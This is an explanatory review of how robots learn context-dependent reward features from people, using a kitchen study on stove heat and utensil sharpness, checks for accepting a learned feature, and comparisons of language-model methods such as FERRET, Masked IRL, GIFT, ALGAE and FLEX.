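Participants rated all the taught models significantly higher than the base feature, and the 50-answer models significantly higher than the 25-answer ones. Another 50 answers added only 0.4 points, which was not significant, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a small gain. Fifty answers, or about five minutes of work, seems a sensible point to stop and let the person look at the result.

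For stove distance, the 25-answer model ranked no better than the base feature, even though its average rating was higher. People disagreed sharply about the base feature. Assuming nobody gave tied ranks, the published mean and standard deviation fit only one set of rankings, in which seven people put the base feature last, one put it third, two second and two first. The two who put it first preferred plain distance to everything they had taught the robot, perhaps because heat mattered little to them. Two participants had written that they wanted the hand kept out of a zone around the stove, without saying that the zone should grow with heat, but the paper doesn't link these descriptions to the rankings.

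The choice of questions may also have affected the results. All 12 participants answered the same 100 random pairs. If the pairs came in the same order, an uninformative first 25 would have weakened everyone's 25-answer model.

### What the ratings leave open

The base feature had no label, but it was easy to recognize because its colours stayed the same when the slider moved. Participants had just written down how they wanted heat or sharpness to matter, and one of the four statements they rated was about whether the model was responsive to their input. They were therefore likely to rate the base feature low however good the taught models were. The rise in ratings from 25 to 50 answers is better evidence because both models were trained on the participant's answers.

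A harder test would add a model taught by another participant. If people rated a stranger's model as highly as their own, either a shared model would be good enough or people couldn't tell the difference. The second possibility is realistic. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these swaps. They probably hold firmer views about knives near their own bodies than about unfamiliar text, and the viewer let them compare the models as often as they liked. Still, if people see only one model, their agreement that it reflects their preference is weak evidence.

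The study also didn't test whether people would bring up a context effect unprompted, because the researchers told participants which context element to teach. The viewer varied only one context element and held the others at zero, so someone teaching the stove feature could see the effect of heat but not whether that effect changed with the utensil.

Finally, participants judged pictures of a feature and never saw a robot act on it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) distinguishes explanations that show a reward's features and weights from those that show the behaviour it leads to. A picture can look right even if the feature produces the wrong behaviour. For example, a person may approve of a wide, evenly dark area around a hot stove. But if the robot has to cross that area to reach a plate, the feature doesn't favour a path around the burner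 itself, because its value is the same throughout the area.

### How much people differed

Six of the 12 participants wrote the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay farther from the person. Two others added that spoons and spatulas are equally sharp. The remaining four each wanted something different. One didn't mind where the spoon and spatula went, but wanted the fork and knife to stay outside a certain range. Another wanted a permanent safety zone that no utensil could enter, with a larger zone for sharper ones.

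For the stove, 7 of the 12 people wanted the robot's hand to stay farther away as the heat increased. One of the other five wanted the robot to stay at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on, at any heat. Another accepted the general rule "except when there's a spatula in hand".

These counts are rough. A single reviewer sorted the descriptions and grouped together those that gave no specific details, so two people who both wrote "farther when hotter" were counted as agreeing, even though one might want 10 cm of clearance and the other 50 cm. The reviewer also counted two fairly similar requests for a zone around the stove as separate preferences. The sample is too small to show whether most people share the general rule. With 7 out of 12, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

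A manufacturer could still use the general rule as a default, but it would have to choose the distances, and the robot would behave wrongly for some customers in predictable ways. If the default lets the hand pass over a cold stove, it will bother a customer who always wants that space kept clear, and the stove is cold for most of the day. If the default keeps every utensil away from a hot stove, the robot can't stir a pan for a customer who wanted an exception for spatulas. A more cautious default would help the first customer but not the second.

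Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that shared preferences could be a starting point, but consider personalization crucial. One way to combine the two would be to train a feature on earlier customers' answers, then ask each new customer mainly about cases where the earlier ones disagreed. A good first question would be about a hand above a cold stove.

A designer could also offer several defaults. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) aims to learn representative rewards from users with diverse preferences. Its 30 users differ in how much weight they give each feature, whereas the people in the kitchen study disagreed about how context should change a single feature. To find representative stove features, the designer would therefore have to group people by their answers to feature questions. New customers could then compare three or four candidates in the viewer and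 teach their own only if none fits.

### A checklist for accepting a feature

Checking a robot can take less effort than teaching it. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves that a constant number of questions can be enough to test whether a robot's values match a person's, while the number needed to learn the person's reward grows logarithmically. The proof doesn't cover calibrated features taught by real people, but a short test is still worthwhile. For the stove feature, a designer could use the following checks, though the numbers in them are guesses.

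1. **Extreme contexts.** Show the feature with the stove exactly off, barely on and at full heat. Repeat this with the dullest and sharpest utensils, and ask the person to point out anything that looks wrong.
2. **A stranger's model.** Show the person's own model next to one that someone else taught, without saying which is which.
3. **Held-out questions.** Ask 20 questions that played no part in training, including at least five with the stove off in both states.
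4. **Repeated questions.** Ask 10 earlier questions again, preferably on another day, with the two states in the opposite order.
5. **Trial motions.** Have the robot plan movements past the stove at each heat, and let the person watch them.

If the feature fails, the designer can collect more answers about the contexts where it went wrong, retrain it and test it again with new questions.

The repeated questions should include both easy and close cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People hardly ever changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on the right choice, but on controversial choices they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. A person who changes their answer about a hand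 directly over a hot burner was probably not paying attention, while one who changes their answer on a close case may just have no firm preference.

Ten repeats are enough to catch serious inconsistency. If the designer investigates whenever three or more answers change, someone who changes 10% of their answers would trigger an investigation about 7% of the time, and someone who guesses between two options would trigger one about 95% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends small sets of repeated items. In one of its datasets, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

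Repeating a question can't reveal that the person misunderstood it. Someone who takes "better respects stove distance" to mean "is farther from the stove" can answer with perfect consistency, and the model will learn the wrong function and still pass the held-out test. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks miss this kind of error in general. The designer can ask the person to explain a few answers aloud, especially any in which they preferred the farther of two hands near a cold stove.

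The repeats also help set a fair pass mark for the held-out questions. If a person gives the same answer to a repeated two-way choice 82% of the time, and their slips are independent, about 10% of their answers are slips. Even a perfect model would then agree with only about 90% of the held-out answers. Twenty questions also give a very imprecise estimate, since a model that matches 16 of them could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A low score can therefore rule out a bad model, but 20 questions are too few to show that a model is good.

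Summarizing the held-out results in a single score can make them easier to use. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) measure how well a reward's rankings agree with a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. They asked 11 practitioners to adjust the reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences. Rewards from practitioners who saw the score led to landings on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others.

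This score doesn't work for the cold stove, because its formula divides by zero if the person answers "equal" to every question. A simpler check is to count how many of those pairs the model scores within, say, 0.1 of each other.

A model can also get worse while its agreement on held-out questions stays high. When Wu reversed 10% of the training answers for a reward model that judges text, the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank.

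Accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee good movements either, so the checklist includes trial motions. These can follow the format of *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), in which participants watched a real robot carry out three movements based on the reward they had taught, then rated statements such as "The robot did what I wanted." For the stove, the designer should show at least one movement at each heat, with a start and a goal on opposite sides of the burner.

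The first trials should run in simulation because a real arm would need a safety filter. Merker and colleagues point out that such a filter would hide the mistakes the test is meant to find. Once the simulated movements look right, the designer can try them on the real arm with the burner off and the heat reading set to full. The participant should know about the false reading and have a stop button.

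Trial motions are better for finding a problem than for explaining it, which may be why watching the robot didn't improve people's demonstrations in the earlier study by Merker and colleagues. A bad path past the stove could come from the stove feature, its weight or another feature. To test the stove feature, the designer can plan the same movement again using only that feature and a small penalty for path length. If the path still passes too close to the burner even when the penalty is very small, the stove feature probably needs more teaching. If the path now looks right, the designer should check the weights and the other features first.

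## When the robot lacks the feature or the context variable

If the robot doesn't record the stove's heat, its inputs are the same for a hot burner and a cold one, so no amount of teaching can correct its stove feature. The robot can also lack a base feature, for example if nobody has written a function for its distance to a phone. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues leave both problems to the designer. Their method assumes that the base features exist and that the state contains the context, though they note that base features can be hand-written, learned or generated by a language model.

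### An open cup and a closed cup

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested what happens when the context variable is missing. In one experiment, a robot arm should keep away from a laptop while carrying an open cup but may pass over it with a closed one. For the open cup, the robot received ordinary feature traces, in which the hand starts above the laptop and moves away. For the closed cup, it received an equal number of "no preference" traces, which train the learner to give every state along the path the same value, much as tie answers do. The researchers generated all the traces themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well other people would teach the difference.

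Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the original trace method, receives the robot's state and the objects' positions but nothing about the cup's lid, so it could only learn the same feature for both cups. The other three learners are versions of a new method, FERRET, which also receives yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an object is open, fragile or hot. Two versions treat the scene as a graph of linked objects and had almost no error for the closed cup. The third, the relational version, considers each object separately in relation to the hand and seems to have distinguished the cups less well.

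Calibrated features would have the same problem. Suppose a person compares a hand above the laptop with a hand well away from it, picking the farther hand when the cup is open and answering "equal" when it is closed. If the state leaves out the lid, the learner receives one question with two conflicting answers. With the tenfold weight on ties, it would learn the small raw difference of about 0.18 from the earlier example. Rescaling would then stretch that difference, along with any noise of similar size, to the full range from 0 to 1. The finished feature would treat every cup as open, and its values would not reveal the conflict. The designer could still detect the conflict during training because the loss on choices would stay high.

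Adding the lid to the state fixes this, but the robot has to get that information from somewhere. Ngui and colleagues entered the attributes by hand. A language model can suggest that heat matters but can't measure it, so a robot in a home would need a heat sensor for the stove, or a camera system that recognizes lids.

### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

Even a robot that records everything may not know which object a correction is about. Suppose its hand passes over a laptop with a cup beside it, and a person wants the hand farther from the laptop. They can drag the arm away, which changes all three features, or move the laptop, which changes only one.

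| | Before | After dragging the arm | After moving the laptop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand to laptop | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hand to cup | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Path length | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Ngui and colleagues call the second kind of correction an *environment edit*. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable, so the improvement must come from the moved object.

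They tried both kinds of correction with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that it could ignore. When the traces moved the robot, all the learners learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had started, rather than the laptop alone. When the traces moved the laptop, the relational version learned a feature close to the correct one. The two graph versions marked too wide an area around the laptop, and the original method couldn't connect the feature to the laptop. The relational version was the best at identifying the object, although it had been the weakest of the three at handling the lid. A designer who needs both abilities should probably test more than one version.

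An edit identifies the object, but it can leave open why the object mattered. Moving the laptop away from the hand may also move it away from the cup, and perhaps the person was worried that the cup on the table would tip over. An edit can express a preference about two objects that are both standing on the table, which no movement of the arm can do. The graph versions have links between objects that could represent such a preference.

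People can also edit an object's condition. Ngui and colleagues collect traces in extended reality, where a person can swap an empty virtual cup for a full one, or put a virtual robot in a dangerous position, without risking any damage. For the stove, the person could turn down a virtual burner until the robot's path became acceptable. Under the formula for the simulated people, a hand at a normalized distance of 0.5 is fully acceptable up to about 6% of full heat. The limit is about 32% at a distance of 0.75 and about 56% at 0.9, where (0.9 + 1)² + 2(0.56 − 1)² − 3 is about 1, the fully acceptable value. Three edits would show roughly how the safe distance grows with heat. They wouldn't show how quickly the value falls once the hand is too close, so the person would still need to answer some comparisons. Ngui and colleagues plan to use edits at the boundary of what is acceptable to learn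 reward weights, but haven't tested this yet.

### Using an instruction to mark what matters

The person can say "Stay away from the laptop" instead of moving it. Masked IRL, the mug-handover method from Hwang and colleagues, uses such instructions to narrow down what a demonstration could mean. A language model marks the relevant numbers in the state, and a penalty reduces how much the reward depends on the others, such as where the person was standing.

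For each of five features, the simulated people in the experiment could want the robot close to something, want it far away, or not care. This gives 242 preferences, leaving out the person who cares about nothing. The method performed up to 15% better, with up to 4.7 times less data, than a simpler reward that received the instruction as an extra input. Setting the unmarked numbers to zero also worked well with perfect masks, but it did poorly with the language model's own masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

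The quality of the masks depended on how clear the instruction was.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop" | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

To clarify an instruction, the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person said "Stay away" and their path curves around the laptop, they probably meant the laptop. The model found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Clarifying removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks but also hid slightly more of the relevant ones, which is the more harmful error.

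Masked IRL with clarified instructions did 21.4% better on new preferences than the simpler reward with ambiguous instructions. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run. They also tested the method on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts. The shortfall between the movements it chose and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the simpler reward, or 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

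The same penalty might help with calibrated features. Only five of the 23 numbers in the kitchen state affect the simulated people's stove function: the horizontal positions of the hand and the stove, and the heat. A network trained on 100 answers has to learn that the other 18 don't matter. A language model could mark the five in advance, and the penalty would discourage the network from using the rest. Nobody seems to have tried this. The penalty should be mild, because the utensil would also matter for the participant who wanted an exception for spatulas.

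### Applying an old reward to new objects

A robot that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop may have no feature for a tablet. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) lets the robot reuse its old reward by inferring what the person was trying to achieve. A language model compares a few demonstrations with ordinary paths through the same scenes, such as the shortest ones, and describes the intent behind the difference. The description should be general, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics", because "avoid coffee above laptop" would not help with a tablet.

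In a new scene, the language model checks each object against this intent. It matches each relevant object to the training object that played the same role and labels everything else a distractor. The objects keep their positions, so the old reward scores the tablet as if it were a laptop in the same place, and the robot needs no further training.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks using more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They compared it with matching objects by appearance, matching them by verbal description, and asking a language model to match them without telling it the intent. GIFT was better at predicting which of two movements the person would prefer. Its lead over the next best method was 7% for placing a mug and for sweeping paper away from a spill, and 20% for packing a backpack and for storing items in a drawer. The backpack task shows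 why the simpler methods fail. When the person was packing art supplies, a toothbrush seemed similar to a paintbrush in name and appearance, and modelling clay seemed unrelated.

An intent can also capture some context. If the scene description mentions that a cup is empty, the language model may label an intent about liquids as not applying to it. But the label is only yes or no, so a cup with a little coffee left would count the same as a full one.

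Matching also requires that the robot should treat both objects the same way. The paper gives a limit on the error from matching, which depends on how dissimilar the two objects are under the intent. With yes-or-no matching, the dissimilarity of a matched pair is zero, so the limit relies on the assumption that both objects should have the same reward. A robot that matched a toaster to a stove would stay as far from the toaster as from a stove, which is probably farther than necessary. Passing the toaster's temperature to a calibrated stove feature might help, but the feature would still have the shape that people taught for stoves.

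The method also depends on inferring an intent of the right breadth. A few demonstrations with a paintbrush fit both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first intent includes modelling clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models vary unpredictably in how general an intent they infer, and that the method can't yet abstain when its uncertainty is high.

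### Writing and editing features

If no existing feature will do, a language model can write a new one. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, do this in a loop, with a method called ALGAE:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward.
2. A language model compares this path with the person's demonstration and names one feature that could explain the difference.
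3. The language model writes code to compute the feature from the state.
4. The robot relearns its weights from the demonstrations, and the loop repeats if its path still differs too much.

In simulated tests with a robot arm, the objects were in different positions than during training. On a scale where the worst path scores 0 and the best scores 1, ALGAE scored 0.93 when the missing feature was distance to a laptop. A network that learned from the whole state scored 0.38, no better than choosing paths at random. For distance to a person, ALGAE scored only 0.53, the same as a language model that wrote all the features and weights without seeing a demonstration. The program used the true features to decide when to stop the loop, which a real robot couldn't do.

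ALGAE might handle a hot stove incorrectly. If the language model simply adds heat as a new feature, the heat term will cancel when two paths past the same burner are compared, as explained earlier. The language model would have to write a feature that combines heat with distance. It could do this in one line of code, but the published tests didn't require it.

Adding features is only one of the edits a robot may need. The method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, called FLEX, takes a correction in ordinary language and makes up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

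- **Add** a feature if the existing ones don't cover the correction.
- **Generalize** a feature that is too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronics.
- **Mask** a feature that no longer matters.

The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a small grid world, using the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Start with every feature, then mask | One open-ended request |
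| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

For the open-ended request, the same language model had to write a complete new list of features. Its poor results suggest that breaking the problem into steps helped, at least for GPT-4o, the model used here. In separate tests of each step, adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalizing in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would produce at least one wrong edit. A designer should therefore show people the resulting list of features and let them undo changes.

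In a longer test with a simulated arm, a missing feature goes unnoticed at first. The person tells the robot to stay away from a laptop. A phone then appears right next to the laptop, and the robot avoids both, so the person has nothing to correct. The robot still has no feature for phones, but this becomes apparent only when someone takes the laptop away. The person then says "Don't spill on my phone too", and FLEX broadens the laptop feature to all electronics. A kitchen designer can look for similar gaps by removing one object at a time in simulation.

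FLEX can generalize across objects, but the published version can't distinguish a hot stove from a cold one. In its kitchen test, the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove", and the correct edit broadens the stove feature to all heat sources, including a kettle. But the scene description lists "heat_source" as a fixed property of the stove, so the robot would keep avoiding the stove after someone turned it off. The designer would have to replace that label with a current reading. A label such as "hot now" would let the robot stop avoiding a cold stove, but it would need a temperature to keep farther away from a hotter one.

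Twelve people also tried FLEX by typing corrections for a simulated arm, after the researchers told them which preference to teach. They rated it significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unwanted changes. When FLEX was compared with a method that starts from every feature and applies a mask, only the difference in understanding intent was clearly significant.

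### Words with pushes, and reasons with preferences

A robot that has all the features it needs may still misunderstand a correction. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a physical push with whatever the person says at the same time. A language model decides which features the words are about, how much their weights should change and how confident it is. The robot then updates each weight separately:

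new weight = old weight + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] × push + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] × words

Here, "push" is how much the push changed the feature, and "words" is the change in weight that the language model suggests. The number σ² is large when the language model's suggestion is uncertain, and Λ is large when the words aren't about this feature. If Λ is 1 and σ² is 0.1, "words" is multiplied by 0.91 and "push" by 0.09. If σ² is 10, with Λ still at 1, the two factors swap. If Λ is 100, neither source changes the weight much.

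In a driving simulator with a traffic cone and a puddle, combining pushes with words reduced the error in the learned weights to 0.076, from 0.594 with pushes alone. Words alone did about as well in simulation, where every phrase corresponded directly to a feature. By contrast, fifteen non-expert drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the robot's features, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. With these drivers, the combination had a significantly lower error than either source alone.

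However, QuickLAP cannot store a context effect. Suppose the robot takes a detour around a cold stove, and the person pushes the arm back and says "It's off." QuickLAP can only change weights, so it may reduce the stove weight, which would also make the robot pass closer to a hot stove. If the robot already had a calibrated stove feature, it would have no reason to take the detour.

Reasons can make comparisons clearer too. ReCouPLe (Hwang et al.) represents movements and reasons as vectors in the same space. It splits each movement's vector into a part in the direction of the reason's vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the person's preference. A strict version also pushes the two remainders to contribute equally to the movements' rewards.

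In the main test, a robot handled the larger of two cubes. In training for the picking task, the larger cube was always red, so a learner could succeed using colour alone. After the colours were swapped, a reward trained on comparisons from two tasks ranked 60% of picking movements correctly. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised this to 82%. In a related test, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still produced 78%. In a test with four tasks, however, the strict version scored 86% on pulling, below the 91% from ordinary comparisons. Programs generated all the preferences and reasons, so real people's vaguer explanations remain untested.

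The wording of the reason probably matters for context effects. "The burner was on" names the context element, but if both paths pass the same burner, its heat can't explain why the person preferred one of them. "It went too close to a hot burner" also names the feature, distance from the burner. A designer could ask for both, perhaps with a form such as "I prefer this one because ___, which matters when ___".

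### Masks and gradual effects

Like the switch described earlier, a binary mask can mark stove distance as relevant but can't represent how its effect grows with heat. For a hand at a normalized distance of 0.75, the simulated people's formula gives a stove value of 1 at a quarter of full heat, 0.56 at half heat and 0.06 at full heat. A binary mask would mark stove distance as relevant in all three cases, and the robot would use the base value of 0.75 each time, so it would have no more reason to move away at full heat than at a quarter. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues give this as the main difference between their method and earlier work that switched features on and off.

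Masked IRL is harder to compare because its mask applies to the numbers in the state. If the language model marks heat as relevant, the reward network can learn a gradual effect, but it would have to learn the shape of that effect from demonstrations. The published experiments included no variable like heat. The mask would reduce the number of state variables the network uses, which could make the shape easier to learn.

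The methods therefore fill different gaps.

| Method | What it can supply | What the robot must already have | Context effects in the experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FERRET | Which object or attribute matters | Object positions and attributes | Open or closed cup |
| Masked IRL | Which numbers in the state matter | Those numbers | None |
| GIFT | Matches for new objects | A learned reward and object descriptions | Objects relevant or irrelevant to an intent |
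| ALGAE | Code for a missing feature | A state from which to compute it | None |
| FLEX | New, broader or fewer features | A list of object properties | None within a task |
| QuickLAP | Better weights | All the features | None |
| ReCouPLe | Which aspect explains a preference | Recordings of the movements | None |
| Calibrated features | How context changes a feature | The base feature and the context variable | Gradual changes in heat, sharpness, fullness and weight |

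None of the language-based experiments gradually varied a condition such as heat, so there is little evidence on whether words alone can teach a gradual effect. People can say "keep farther away when it's hotter", but they rarely say how much farther. FLEX, for example, uses language only to choose features, so it learns nothing about the feature's weight from a correction such as "Stay even further away from the laptop".

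### Common sense and personal preferences

Language models in these methods either interpret what a person has said, as when Masked IRL turns "Stay away from the laptop" into a mask, or use general knowledge to guess what the person wants, as when GIFT extends a rule about laptops to tablets. Guessing works only if the person wants what most people want, but interpreting an instruction can work even for unusual preferences. Many of the simulated people in Masked IRL wanted the mug close to the laptop, and the instruction made that clear.

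Most of the tests of guessing used preferences that almost everyone shares. FLEX had to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper and a bowling ball away from glass. High scores on such tasks show that a language model can apply common knowledge about spills and fires, but not that it can infer a particular person's preferences. Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE works only where the language model's expectations agree with the desired behaviour. According to the FLEX paper, FLEX's common-sense reasoning breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

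In the kitchen study, five of the 12 participants had preferences that differed from the rule a language model would probably guess, which is to stay farther from a hotter stove. Most of the experiments above used GPT-4o, and today's much stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes in interpreting instructions. But even a better model can't tell from "be careful near the stove" whether someone means 10 cm or 50 cm.

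One remedy is for the robot to ask the person. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a language model lists the preferences that could explain a person's instruction and demonstrations, and the robot asks when the model is uncertain. This helps when instructions are clearly ambiguous, but less when the model is confident because most people would share the same preference. For example, if the model were confident that nobody minds a hand above a cold stove, the robot would not ask the participant who did mind.

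For a calibrated feature, the designer can use the language model to list what might matter. For the laptop, the list might include cup fullness, whether the cup has a lid, and whether the laptop is closed. The designer would check which of these the robot can measure and add sensors where necessary. The person would then choose the ones that matter, add any missing from the list, and answer about 50 contextual feature queries to teach the robot how they affect the feature.

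This combination is untested, but it has a simple check. The designer can look for pairs of questions that the person answered differently even though the robot recorded almost the same state for both. If the person gives the same two answers when the robot repeats the original scenes, they are probably responding to something the robot doesn't record. The designer can then show them the two scenes side by side and ask what the difference is.
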